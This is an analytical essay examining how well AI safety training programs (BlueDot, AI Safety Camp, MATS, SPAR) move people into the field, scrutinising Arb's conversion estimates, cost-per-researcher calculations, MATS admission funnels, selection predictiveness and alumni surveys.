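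The number of jobs is another constraint. If BlueDot's 10,000 alumni had matched the 2022 net gain of 31%, they would have added 3,100 people to the field, more than the upper end of Erwan's estimate for its entire size. A program that trains thousands of people a year can't keep matching the rate of the 342-person 2022 class unless the field grows very quickly.

Erwan expected the change to go the other way. In the 2022 follow-up, BlueDot Impact says that since that class it has improved the exercises, trained facilitators who each lead five to ten groups, and started closing groups with low attendance so that everyone has engaged classmates. There were also more openings in AI safety by 2024. These are sensible reasons for optimism, but BlueDot doesn't appear to have published a comparable career follow-up for any later class.

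The 2025 job advertisement allows a rough check. If all 123 people from the 2022 class were among the 1,000 alumni in high-impact jobs, then so were 877 of the other 4,658 or so alumni. That is 19%, about half the rate of the 2022 class. Many of these other alumni had taken a course only in 2024, so their rate may have risen since. But "high-impact jobs" probably includes work outside AI safety, in which case fewer than 19% had entered the field.

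## AI Safety Camp: an outside estimate of how many new researchers a program produces

AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time research projects, paid Arb Research, a research consultancy, to assess the program's effect on its participants' careers. BlueDot's staff made a similar assessment themselves when they judged which members of the 2022 class their course had redirected into AI safety. In a report published in January 2024, Holton and Yagudin of Arb estimated that 5–10% of AI Safety Camp participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

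The camp began in 2018 and is aimed mainly at newcomers. Participants join a team, work on a research project under a mentor or project lead, and write up their findings. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an essay based on interviews with participants and mentors, puts the work at about a hundred hours. The 11th camp, scheduled for January to April 2026, was online. The camp takes more work than a reading group but much less than a full-time fellowship, so participants can keep a job.

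The organizers paid Arb $10,000 for the assessment. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp, and the organizers list Arb among the organizations that grew out of it. Sam Holton investigated independently, but Yagudin, Leech and the organizers could comment before publication. These ties are a good reason to check the calculations, and the assessment gives enough numbers to do so. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* reports that none of the other 16 programs in its audit has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

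### From 66% to 1.6%

Arb surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 people answered, just under 10% of the total. It also looked up the careers of 101 participants in camps 4 to 6. Holton and Yagudin chose those camps because all three ran online and had ended long enough ago for participants to have published something since.

| Measure | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any written work on AI or AI safety | 67 of 101 | 66% |
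| Published after the camp but not before | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| Plausibly changed course after the camp | 8 of 101 | 8% |
| Called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| The same four, out of all participants | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

The 66% figure includes posts on LessWrong, some of which may predate the camp or be write-ups of the camp project. The figure shows that most participants were active in AI or AI safety at some point, but not that the camp changed anything.

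Holton and Yagudin counted people who had no publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, excluding the camp project and any work that followed from it. They found 21, which they call optimistic because it assumes that none of them would have published without the camp.

They then checked the 21 individually and removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight who had plausibly changed course towards AI safety. One was Fabien Roger, who by 2024 worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

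This filter can err in both directions because it is based on people's experience, not their intentions. It would exclude a machine-learning researcher who turned to safety because of the camp, even though that is a real conversion. A student with no research experience would still be counted, even if they had wanted a safety career for years. BlueDot's redirected group was 6% of the 2022 class, close to Arb's 8%, but BlueDot classified people by their stated plans rather than their experience.

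The denominator also includes people who couldn't have counted as converts because they had published before the camp. Of the 101 participants, 48 had some publication on AI or AI safety, and 21 of those were new authors, which leaves up to 27 who had published earlier. Excluding all 27 would make the eight converts 11% of 74 people.

Four of the 24 survey respondents believed that the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going, which is closer to acceleration than to a change of career. Each respondent changes the result by about four percentage points, and the count varies within the assessment, which later refers to five people who called the camp pivotal. One of the five is Leech, co-founder and director of Arb, which carried out the assessment. If Leech is also among the four, excluding him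 leaves 3 of 23, or 13%.

The lowest estimate assumes that the camp converted none of the 225 people who didn't answer the survey. If those people were no more likely than respondents to be converts, the true share is between 1.6% and 17%. The survey is therefore consistent with a share of 5–10%, but also with one of 2%.

### Why Arb settled on 5–10%

Holton and Yagudin consider the 7.9% from the career search the most reasonable figure, given the biases in survey data. Holton widened it to 5–10% and gave this range a 70% chance of being right if the camp continued in the same form.

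That range is probably too narrow. If eight out of 101 people convert, chance alone gives a 70% interval of about 6% to 11% for the underlying rate. The range therefore barely allows for mistakes about who the eight were, or for differences between these camps and later ones.

One commenter objected that the format, leadership and participants had changed too much between camps to evaluate them together. Holton agreed that the early in-person camps probably attracted people who were already more committed, and said this was a reason to trust the data from camps 4 to 6 more than the survey.

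The same problem applies to later camps, where the old conversion rate may not hold because the program is larger and has a different structure. Camp 4 had 32 participants, not counting research leads. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* gives a total of 159 for the 2024 camp, which had only two staff. AI Safety Camp's funding case for that period also describes a new format in which the staff help research leads plan their own projects.

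Admissions have probably become more selective too. A commenter recalled that the 2018 camp accepted about 80% of applicants. For the 2025 camp, AI Safety Camp reports 405 applications for 32 projects. If each team had five members, about 40% of applicants could have taken part. Tighter selection alone could raise the conversion rate.

### Publication as a measure of entry

Publications are easy to find, and most show when the author started, but many jobs in AI safety don't produce any. Marcel Mir, commenting on a 2025 funding appeal by AI Safety Camp, described joining the ninth camp after a law degree, working there on a way to meet the EU's transparency rules, and then getting a job at a policy nonprofit in Brussels. JJ Hepburn attended the third camp, helped organize the fourth and then joined the nonprofit AI Safety Support. Neither attended any of the three camps that Arb searched,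 but a publication count could easily miss careers like theirs.

Another gap in the estimate is its coverage of engineers. Holton and Yagudin mention Michael Pokorny, who moved from software engineering at Google to an AI safety team at OpenAI, though they think the camp played a smaller part in that move.

The rule against counting follow-on work is strict, and it can also exclude people whose careers grew directly out of the camp. Of the people who called the camp pivotal in Arb's survey, Holton and Yagudin considered Lucius Bushnaq the most impactful. Bushnaq later wrote that the project he began at camp 6 continued for two years, first on grants and then at Apollo Research, a safety organization. No publication from that project would have counted. Arb did need some rule of this kind, because otherwise everyone who wrote up a camp project could look like a new researcher.

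In other ways, the measure overcounts new researchers. It covers work on AI as well as AI safety, so a paper unrelated to safety could qualify. One publication also doesn't show that the author stayed in the field or that anyone paid them. As Holton and Yagudin point out, the camp draws on people already interested in AI safety, some of whom would have started publishing anyway.

These errors affect the 21% and the 7.9% differently. Arb reviewed each of the 21 people before choosing the eight, which should have removed some who didn't belong. It didn't recheck the other 80 for converts, so the 7.9% can't include anyone who went into policy or operations without publishing. The remaining risk of overcounting is that some of the eight had already planned to enter the field.

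The time participants had to publish also matters, because academic papers can take a year or more to appear. Those in camp 4 had more than three years before the assessment, and those in camp 6 had about two.

None of the five estimates is a placement rate for paid work. The closest figure in the assessment is the 71% of survey respondents (17 of 24) who had a job or side project related to AI safety, but side projects may be unpaid.

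### What a new researcher costs

Holton and Yagudin also estimated the cost of each additional researcher:

cost per new researcher = annual budget / (participants × conversion rate)

The organizers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Arb assumed about 100 participants a year and a conversion rate of 5% or 10%.

| Annual budget | 10% converted | 5% converted |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
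| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The assessment's summary gives only the two middle results, as a range of $12,000 to $30,000. The highest result is ten times the lowest, and the gap would be wider if the conversion rate were less certain. At a conversion rate of 1.6%, Arb's lowest estimate, each new researcher would cost $37,000 to $187,000.

The calculation assumes that the budget doesn't affect the conversion rate, but it may. In the 2025 appeal, $70,000 would have paid three organizers to run 35 projects, and most of the additional money in the $300,000 budget was for stipends of $1,000 to $1,500 per person. If stipends help people finish their projects and stay in the field, the $60,000 estimate is too high, because it combines the largest budget with the lower conversion rate.

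AI Safety Camp asked for up to $126,000 to cover the basic costs of its 12th camp. With Arb's other assumptions unchanged, that would be about $13,000 to $25,000 per new researcher.

Holton and Yagudin compare the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants to individuals working on or studying AI safety. Its grants for learning research skills ("upskilling") averaged $53,000 a year. They argue that the camp's cost per new researcher is similar or lower, even if every one of these grants produced a researcher who would otherwise never have joined the field.

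That assumption favors the grants. If half the recipients would have become researchers anyway, the cost per additional researcher would be $106,000. But the $53,000 is an annual rate, and grants can be shorter than a year. A six-month grant at the same rate would cost $26,500, lower than two of the four estimates for the camp.

The comparison is loose mainly because the two programs pay for different amounts of training. A year of funded study should bring someone much closer to a research job than a hundred hours on a team project. Camp alumni may need a grant or a fellowship afterwards. One commenter went from the camp to two rounds of MATS and then to about a year of independent research on a grant. The camp's budget covers only the first part of that path, so dividing that budget by the number of new researchers leaves out most of the cost of training them, as well as the unpaid time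 of participants and research leads.

Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the programs work at different stages, but they still compare paying $80,000 to support an existing researcher for a year with paying about $40,000 to create a new one. They don't explain the $40,000, which is higher than both of their middle estimates. Ryan Kidd of MATS said that the program mainly aims to accelerate people into the field. He called the comparison a false equivalence, arguing that funders can't support good researchers unless someone has trained them. He also thought that a shortage of mentors held the field back more than a shortage of money.

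Kidd also objected that the assessment ignored people who learned to lead research by running a camp project. Holton agreed that this was worth studying, and explained that Arb had treated effects it couldn't measure as negligible. The cost estimates may therefore understate what the camp achieves, even if the conversion rate is right.

The estimate also depends on how long new researchers stay in the field. In the comments, Holton assumed that each one cost $30,000 and worked for ten years, which gave 333 years of research per million dollars. Another commenter pointed out that the model Holton was comparing this with discounts future years by 20% annually and gives research engineers much less weight than scientists. Holton then applied the discount, assumed that half the alumni became scientists, ignored the engineers, and got about 75 years. A three-year delay before people entered the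 field would halve that. Arb had no data on how long new researchers stay, though one of the 24 survey respondents had already left AI safety.

### The camp's alumni since the assessment

Arb has not published a comparable follow-up of later camps. Linda Linsefors, one of the organizers, wrote in 2024 that Arb would ask alumni who had done several programs how much each had helped, as part of a second report. That report doesn't appear to be public.

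In a more recent tally, from January 2025, the organizers reported that alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded ten organizations. They label only 29 of the positions on their list as jobs. The list also includes seven internships, four scholarships, one contract and at least 16 founder roles, so the figure of 43 presumably includes some of these. The list that Arb quoted a year earlier had 22 jobs.

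The tally counts positions, and one person may have held several. It also doesn't give the number of participants. If Arb's 249 participants came from the first eight camps, adding the 159 from the ninth gives 408, and 43 positions would be about one for every ten participants. The similarity to Arb's 5–10% is a coincidence, because the tally includes people who would have found the same work without the camp. The organizers say they list only the positions they know about, and that many other alumni are doctoral students or independent researchers. The list includes one job at OpenAI, although the organizers regard jobs there as harmful on balance.

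By the same date, projects that began at the camp had received $1.4 million in grants, up from about $600,000 in Arb's assessment. One project on policies for high-risk AI received $594,000 of this, and another project received $305,000. These grants may have paid for several people's work, but most camp projects received none of the listed grants.

Some alumni who commented on the 2025 appeal estimated how much time the camp had saved them. Hepburn put it at 18 months or more. Ariel Gil, whose camp project became an organization called AI Standards Lab, guessed at least a year. Bushnaq thought that without the camp, finding a job in the field would likely have taken at least a year longer and plausibly would never have happened. All three were supporting a fundraiser, so they are hardly typical of the camp's alumni. Arb's 5–10% estimate covers only people who would not otherwise have joined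 the field, so it leaves out most of the benefit these alumni describe.

The camp's later publications focus on projects. In September 2025, AI Safety Camp listed the results of the tenth camp and said that some projects had helped participants move into full-time safety work, without giving a number. The 2026 funding appeals link to similar lists but give no new count of alumni in jobs.

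## Getting into a research fellowship: the MATS admission figures

Most research fellowships are much harder to get into than AI Safety Camp. The most detailed admission figures come from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a full-time fellowship in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project under a mentor from an organization such as Anthropic, Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute. Some stay on for another 6 to 12 months. One or more mentors lead each "stream", which has its own research agenda, and applicants choose streams much as they would a PhD supervisor. MATS pays fellows a stipend ($19,200 in the winter 2027 round) and covers housing, food and travel.

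Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and took part in its pilot, recalled on the podcast Into AI Safety that the pilot had five participants, all chosen from the first AI safety course at EA Cambridge, the forerunner of BlueDot's. The summer 2026 round had 120 places.

### Who published the figures

The 2026 figures come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 short analyses dated 10 May 2026. The analyses name no author and are on a general web-hosting service instead of MATS's own site, but they are almost certainly MATS's own work. They draw on application forms and mentors' ratings of fellows, and they recommend changes for the next round. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* mentions that someone called Sanyu noticed a fault in the application form, and MATS's staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar* confirms that a program manager of that name runs the application process.

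An AI probably did much of the calculation and writing for these analyses. One of them cites a "CLAUDE.md" file, where users of Anthropic's coding agent keep instructions for it. The written summaries often don't match the tables beside them. For example, the number of applicants who reached the third stage is about 600 in the summaries but 804 in the table. The tables are more reliable where the two conflict.

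### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these counts for summer 2026.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% | A language model |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% | Mainly a composite score |
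| Engaged by at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% | Mentors |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% | Mentors |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% | Mentors' rankings and the number of places |

In a light first screen, applicants described their background and motivation, and a language model rejected the 212 who clearly fell short of a minimum standard.

The composite score removed the most people, 1,187 of the 1,991 who were left. A language model graded each application against written criteria, and MATS combined the grades into one number between 0 and 4. For the empirical track, which 1,683 applicants selected, the formula was:

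composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical grade was for machine-learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how close the applicant's experience was to the streams they wanted. For a physicist with the top research grade of 4 but only distantly related experience, the 0.60 multiplier would lower the research grade to 2.4 and the composite by 0.8 points.

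Mentors made the remaining decisions. They engaged with 519 people, usually by inviting them to an interview or a work test, and put 189 on their ranked lists. Of those 189, 126 received offers and 63 joined the waitlist. An applicant who reached mentors had about a 16% chance of an offer.

That 16% is less certain than the overall 5.7% because MATS has more than one count of the people who reached mentors. The 804 is based on the furthest stage recorded for each person, but other parts of the analysis refer to 1,064 third-stage applicants. With 1,064 as the denominator, the chance of an offer is 12%.

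Offer rates by track range from 6.4% for empirical research to 2.2% for compute infrastructure. These rates don't show which track is easiest to enter, because applicants could select several tracks and an offer counts under every track the person selected, so the track totals add up to 186 offers, 60 more than MATS made.

### Why 2025 has two acceptance rates

Kidd gave the longest series of MATS acceptance rates in the comments below *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025). MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants, or about 7% of those who completed all the stages.

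The 2025 admission rates of 7% and 4.3% refer to the same fellows, first as a share of completed applications and then as a share of first-stage applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for that round, and 7% of 1,454 is about 102 people. If those 102 were 4.3% of first-stage applicants, roughly 2,400 people applied at that stage, and more than 900 of them didn't complete the process.

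The 5.7% for 2026 is a share of everyone who submitted the first-stage form, so the comparable figure is the 4.3%. By that measure, MATS became slightly easier to get into between the two summers, mainly because it had more places. The comparison is imperfect because MATS shortened the form for 2026 to one that most people could finish in one or two hours. A shorter form tends to attract more casual applicants, who lower the acceptance rate without making admission harder for anyone else.

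No 2026 figure is comparable to the 7%, because the people who completed every stage in 2026 had already passed a cut based on the composite score. In 2025, the streams reviewed their own applicants.

| Round | Accepted | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 33% | Not stated |
| Around the start of 2024 | About 15% | Not stated |
| Winter 2024–25 | About 9% (estimate) | Completed applications |
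| Summer 2025 | 4.3% | First-stage applicants |
| Summer 2025 | About 7% | Completed applications |
| Summer 2026 | 5.7% | First-stage applicants |

The 15% comes from Kidd's comment on Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp. The 9% is the 80 scholars MATS expected to accept that winter divided by the 878 completed applications. MATS now tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4–7%, which covers both 2025 figures.

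The same change of denominator affects MATS's claim that its applicant pool has roughly doubled, from 878 in winter 2024–25 to 2,210 in summer 2026. The 2,210 is the number of first-stage forms before MATS removed seven duplicates, while the earlier totals appear to include only people who finished a longer process. Summer 2025 probably had about as many first-stage applicants as summer 2026.

For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 scholars, almost three times as many as MATS expected to take, so a shortage of willing mentors doesn't explain the low admission rates. MATS has also become selective about mentors, accepting only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

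### Whether a lower rate meant stronger fellows

Kidd argued in the 2025 discussion that fellows' technical ability had risen consistently, citing mentors' ratings among other measures. One critic thought the typical participant had become worse over the last few rounds, and that by the end half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth rounds guessed that quality had declined slightly.

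MATS's later analysis doesn't support Kidd's claim about the ratings. From summer 2024 to winter 2026, mentors' average rating stayed between about 7 and 7.5 out of 10, and the share of fellows they rated highly didn't clearly rise. This is weak evidence about quality, though, because the mentors changed from round to round and may have come to expect more. Kidd may also have had earlier rounds in mind.

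### SPAR and other programs

SPAR, which runs part-time research projects, had a much steeper rise in applications. Kairos received 6,000 SPAR applications for a 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. The acceptance rate would be a little over 8% with 500 places and 10% with 600. SPAR is therefore nearly as selective as MATS, even though participants can keep a job or stay at university.

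Kairos says that many of the extra applications were weaker, so a strong applicant's chances will have fallen less than the rise in total applications suggests. Kairos doesn't say whether it counts someone who applied to several projects once or more than once. If it counts them more than once, the share of people accepted is higher than 8–10%.

Programs that ask less of participants have admitted a larger share of applicants. AI Safety Camp had room for perhaps 40% in 2025, and BlueDot offered places to 76% in 2022. Both figures predate the rise in applications that Kairos describes, so they may be out of date.

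People often apply to several programs. Someone MATS rejects may get into another fellowship, so the chance of getting into at least one is higher than any single program's admission rate. Adding up the programs' applicants would count many people more than once.

### People who apply again

Of the 2,200 summer 2026 applicants who said whether they had applied to MATS before, 567 (26%) had. Mentors ranked 15.2% of these repeat applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants.

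MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* concludes that most of this gap comes from the earlier stages and that mentors don't see the two groups very differently, but this seems inconsistent with its own numbers.

| Empirical track | Returning | First-time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached mentors | 278 of 567 (49%) | 513 of 1,633 (31%) | 1.6 |
| Ranked, of those who reached mentors | 72 of 278 (26%) | 75 of 513 (15%) | 1.8 |

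Returning applicants did better at both stages, and their advantage was at least as large with mentors as before. The top row is approximate because the 567 and the 1,633 include people who applied only to other tracks. Among applicants who reached mentors, the two groups had almost the same average composite score, 2.51 and 2.44. Mentors must have seen something the score barely captured, such as a better understanding of the research or a project finished since the last attempt.

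Returning applicants made up 46% of the applicants mentors ranked. A rejection from MATS is therefore weak evidence that someone has left the field, and the acceptance rate for one round understates how many applicants eventually get in. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it regularly accepts candidates after many attempts. In 2026 it also moved to three fellowships a year, which gives applicants more chances.

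Rejected applicants who came close, or who have improved since, are more likely to try again, so these figures don't mean that a typical rejected applicant has a 15% chance of being ranked next time. MATS asked applicants only whether they had applied before, so it can't separate those who narrowly missed a place from those it rejected at the first screen.

### How well selection predicts performance

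For several rounds, MATS used a coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with whether they passed selection and, for those who became fellows, how mentors later rated them.

| Round | Predicting selection | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
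| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

The first column of results gives the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who passed selection had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen applicant who didn't. A useless test would give 0.5. By this measure, the test was a fairly good guide to who got in. Among those who got in, people with higher scores did not get better ratings. The correlation between score and rating across the three rounds combined was about −0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.06.

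MATS treats this as a reason to drop the test or give it less weight. That may be right, but the correlations cover only admitted applicants. A weak coder would usually need some other strength to be admitted, and that strength would also raise their rating. In summer 2025, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission (both correlations were −0.33), which fits this explanation. As with BlueDot's application ratings, the test may still help screen out weak applicants.

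The rest of the application did not predict ratings well either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding score with education, experience and, in the later rounds, reviewers' grades. Together, these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the same three rounds. The paper's summary puts this at less than 25%, but two of the three results are higher.

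Even the higher results probably overstate how well the applications predicted mentors' ratings. MATS fitted each model to between 55 and 67 fellows and measured its accuracy on those same people. With 60 fellows, seven features made of random numbers would explain about 12% of the variation on average. The ratings are also flawed, because mentors' scores for different qualities mostly reflect one overall impression of the fellow. Some of the variation that the applications failed to predict may be noise in the ratings.

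Mentors have not yet rated the summer 2026 fellows, whom MATS chose with the new composite score. The nearest substitute is a take-home test that Anthropic designed for applicants to a large group of streams. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between composite scores and results on that test among 87 people, with a 95% interval of −0.17 to 0.26. These 87 were also a selected group, so the result doesn't show that the composite is useless across all applicants.

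### Just below the line

If applications predict performance this poorly, the last people admitted and the first people rejected may differ very little. The clearest cases are the 63 people on the waitlist. Mentors had said they would take them, but there were too few places to make them initial offers.

Mentors also ranked many people with low scores. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* splits 575 empirical applicants at the mentor stage into ten groups by score. Mentors ranked 38% of the top group and 19% of the bottom one. The rates in between were erratic, with 30% in the third-lowest group and 2% in the fourth-lowest. MATS nonetheless says in its summary that applicants in the lowest groups are almost never ranked, and suggests rejecting everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 people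 whom mentors ranked.

Some of those 32 may have reached mentors by another route. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows people whom MATS let through for reasons other than their composite score. Of the 118 whom a language model had recommended for particular streams, mentors ranked 13 (11%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage. Selecting on the composite score alone would therefore have excluded some people mentors wanted. Rejected applicants as a whole would probably do worse than these 118, since the model had picked them out.

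Another 14 people got through because of high coding scores, and mentors ranked five of them. MATS counts this as a clear success, but the 14 had an average composite score of 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 for everyone at that stage, so their results provide little evidence about applicants with low composite scores.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda runs a separate selection process and trains a group of candidates before choosing fellows. Of Nanda's 23 trainees who also went through the main MATS process, nine passed its second stage and 14 failed. Five of the nine (56%) and eight of the 14 (57%) were eventually ranked. The sample is tiny, and most of the rankings probably came from Nanda's own process, but the similar rates suggest that someone who watches candidates do research may choose quite different people from those with the best applications.

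These results give more reason to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed admission, if MATS can find out what those applicants did next. Many of them already had good prospects. Kidd described a large number of the people MATS rejected as very proficient researchers or engineers, some of whom had worked on AI safety before.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), by an applicant who got into the autumn 2026 round, describes how uneven the process can be. The applicant had no machine-learning experience to put on a résumé and scored 435 out of 600 on a coding test, which seemed low compared with scores posted online. Two other fellowships had already rejected the applicant. The MATS application took 35 to 40 hours. Eight of the nine streams rejected it, and the ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, made an offer.

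## After the fellowship: what MATS alumni report

MATS has published three sets of figures on what its alumni do: a 2024 survey of the first four cohorts, a follow-up of one extension phase, and a table from a 2025 survey. It also gives a placement rate of about 80% in its recruitment posts, without explaining how it calculated the rate.

### The 2024 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni in early to mid 2024 and published the results that September. The survey covered everyone from the first four programs, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. The 72 responses were a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. The headcounts below are calculated from the published percentages.

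| Current work | People | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on AI alignment or control | 35 | 49% |
| Doing alignment research independently | 21 | 29% |
| Either of these | 56 | 78% |
| Working or interning on AI capabilities | 1 | 1.4% |

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and control researchers look for ways to keep those systems safe even if alignment fails. Capabilities work makes AI more powerful. About 15 people were doing something else, including one postdoc on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time.

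The 78% is a snapshot rather than a conversion rate over a fixed period, because some respondents had finished the program about two years earlier and others less than a year earlier. MATS also doesn't report how many respondents already worked on alignment when they joined.

The capabilities figure was originally 7%, or five people. MATS later found that two of the five hadn't completed the program by the cutoff and that two others had replied too late to be included. Adding the two late replies back gives 3 of 74, or 4.1%, according to *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, a collection of Kidd's writing on LessWrong. Kidd considered the 4.1% figure misleading because MATS had left out other late replies too.

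What counts as capabilities work is also unclear. According to MATS, one of the three people worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic, another on both alignment and pretraining there, and the third on startups meant to improve AI safety. The survey may also undercount capabilities work, since people who left safety research have less reason to answer a safety program's survey.

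### What independent research means

Of the 56 people in alignment work, 21 were independent researchers. Many independent researchers live on grants. A grant is evidence of ability, because a funder thought the person's plan was worth paying for, but it is a weaker sign of a lasting career than a salaried job. Kidd has described six-month grant timelines as a pressure on new researchers, and would like some of them to have one or two years of unconditional funding. One respondent, who had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, tried short-term grants and found them too stressful to continue.

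The survey option also didn't specify that the research had to be paid. One description MATS quotes as representative came from someone who was working on an AI Safety Camp project and had just finished an introductory fellowship on another topic. That person was active in the field, but in programs that usually come before MATS.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded MATS and also gave some alumni grants to continue their research. When the same funder pays for both the training and the work that follows, the placement rate partly depends on how much that funder is willing to spend.

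The 49% figure is therefore closer than the 78% figure to the share of alumni who had a position with an employer, though it still includes interns.

### Applying for jobs

Since MATS, 39 respondents (54%) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If all 39 gave details, that is 25 people, or 35% of respondents.

The 64% leaves out applicants who never got past the first round, so it isn't the success rate for everyone who applied. MATS doesn't separate those applicants from people who never applied. At most 25 people had accepted an offer through these applications, so some of the 35 working or interning on alignment must have found their positions another way or already held them.

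MATS asked the successful interviewees how the program had helped. About half (49%) said it had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them credentials employers could recognize, and 8% said MATS had made no contribution. These percentages match 19, 15 and 3 people out of 39.

Many respondents still wanted help. When MATS asked what support would be useful, 39% chose job recommendations and 46% chose connections to research collaborators.

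### What the non-respondents could change

Of about 157 alumni, 56 reported being in alignment work and 85 didn't answer the survey. If none of those 85 were in the field, the true share was 36%. If all of them were, it was 141 of 157, or 90%. The same calculation for the 35 people who reported working or interning on alignment gives a range of 22% to 76%.

| Outcome | Lowest possible | Among respondents | Highest possible |
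|---|---|---|---|
| Any alignment work | 36% | 78% | 90% |
| Working or interning on alignment | 22% | 49% | 76% |

Most of the range above 78% is implausible because it requires non-respondents to have done better than respondents. A few very successful alumni may have been too busy to answer, but probably not enough for non-respondents as a whole to have done better.

The lowest figures are implausible too. Mentors had chosen these people, who then spent months on alignment research, so it would be strange if none of the 85 who didn't answer had stayed in the field. If alumni outside the field were half as likely to answer as those in it, about 100 of the 157 (64%) would have been doing alignment work. The true share would be below 50% only if people outside the field were less than 30% as likely to answer.

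The share of alumni doing alignment work of any kind therefore seems most likely to be between 50% and 78%. Even 50% is a high rate. But this range depends on an assumption about who replies, which can't be tested with the survey data.

### The people who stayed for an extension

The follow-up of the spring 2024 extension covers a smaller group that MATS had selected a second time. The main program that winter had 63 scholars, according to MATS. Fifty people applied to stay for another four months, and MATS accepted 36.

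MATS accepted these 36 people on the basis of their mentors' endorsements, the quality of their research plans and whether they had secured independent funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. None of them dropped out. They had already done well in the main program and convinced a grantmaker, so their later success doesn't represent that of the whole cohort.

About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them. The results were:

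| Involvement in AI safety | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 11 | 61% |
| Some related work | 4 | 22% |
| None | 3 | 17% |

If MATS had reached all 36 alumni, the share working full-time on AI safety could have been from 31% to 81%. With so few people, one person's answer changes the reported result by almost six percentage points.

The employer figures in the summary and main text don't match. In the summary, 6% of the group (one person) worked at a technical safety organization. In the main text, about 17% (three people) had found work at "established orgs". These may be different categories, since MATS also mentions someone who joined a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced AI models, in a technical role outside safety.

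Three of the 18 had neither a paid job nor a PhD place. MATS called this a partial failure of its support for people leaving the program. The reasons it gave include a lack of backup plans and gaps in technical skills or research experience. It also acknowledged that there were fewer safety positions than interested researchers.

MATS also compared outcomes with the plans that 16 people had given at the end of the extension. About 43% had named an existing safety organization as their first choice. MATS found one clear case of someone who then joined one, and that person thought MATS was probably the only reason they were hired. It found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and did so. Two people began or continued a PhD as planned, and one co-founded a safety organization.

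These results suggest that the 61% could change. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, and MATS says that several people were continuing it while they looked for a permanent position. After another year, more of them might have found jobs, or some might have left the field.

The extension is now less exclusive. MATS says 75 of 98 researchers continued into it in 2025, and it is now fully funded by MATS. Later results for extension fellows would cover most of a cohort, so they wouldn't be directly comparable with the 2024 figures.

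### The 2025 survey

MATS ran a larger survey in the third quarter of 2025, which 123 alumni answered. MATS doesn't give a response rate, but a recruitment post a few months later gave MATS's count of its total fellows as 446, which would make the rate roughly 28%.

The published table covers 106 respondents from summer 2023 onwards. It lists each person under the latest phase they attended, so someone who stayed for an extension appears only in the extension row. The counts below are calculated from MATS's percentages.

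| Latest phase | Respondents | Published anything | Received funding | AI safety organization | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Its extension | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Summer 2024 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Its extension | 12 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Its extension | 20 | 15 | 6 | 18 | 14 |
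| Summer 2025 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| Its extension | 18 | 6 | 4 | 17 | 18 |
| Total | 106 | 68 | 49 | 101 | 86 |

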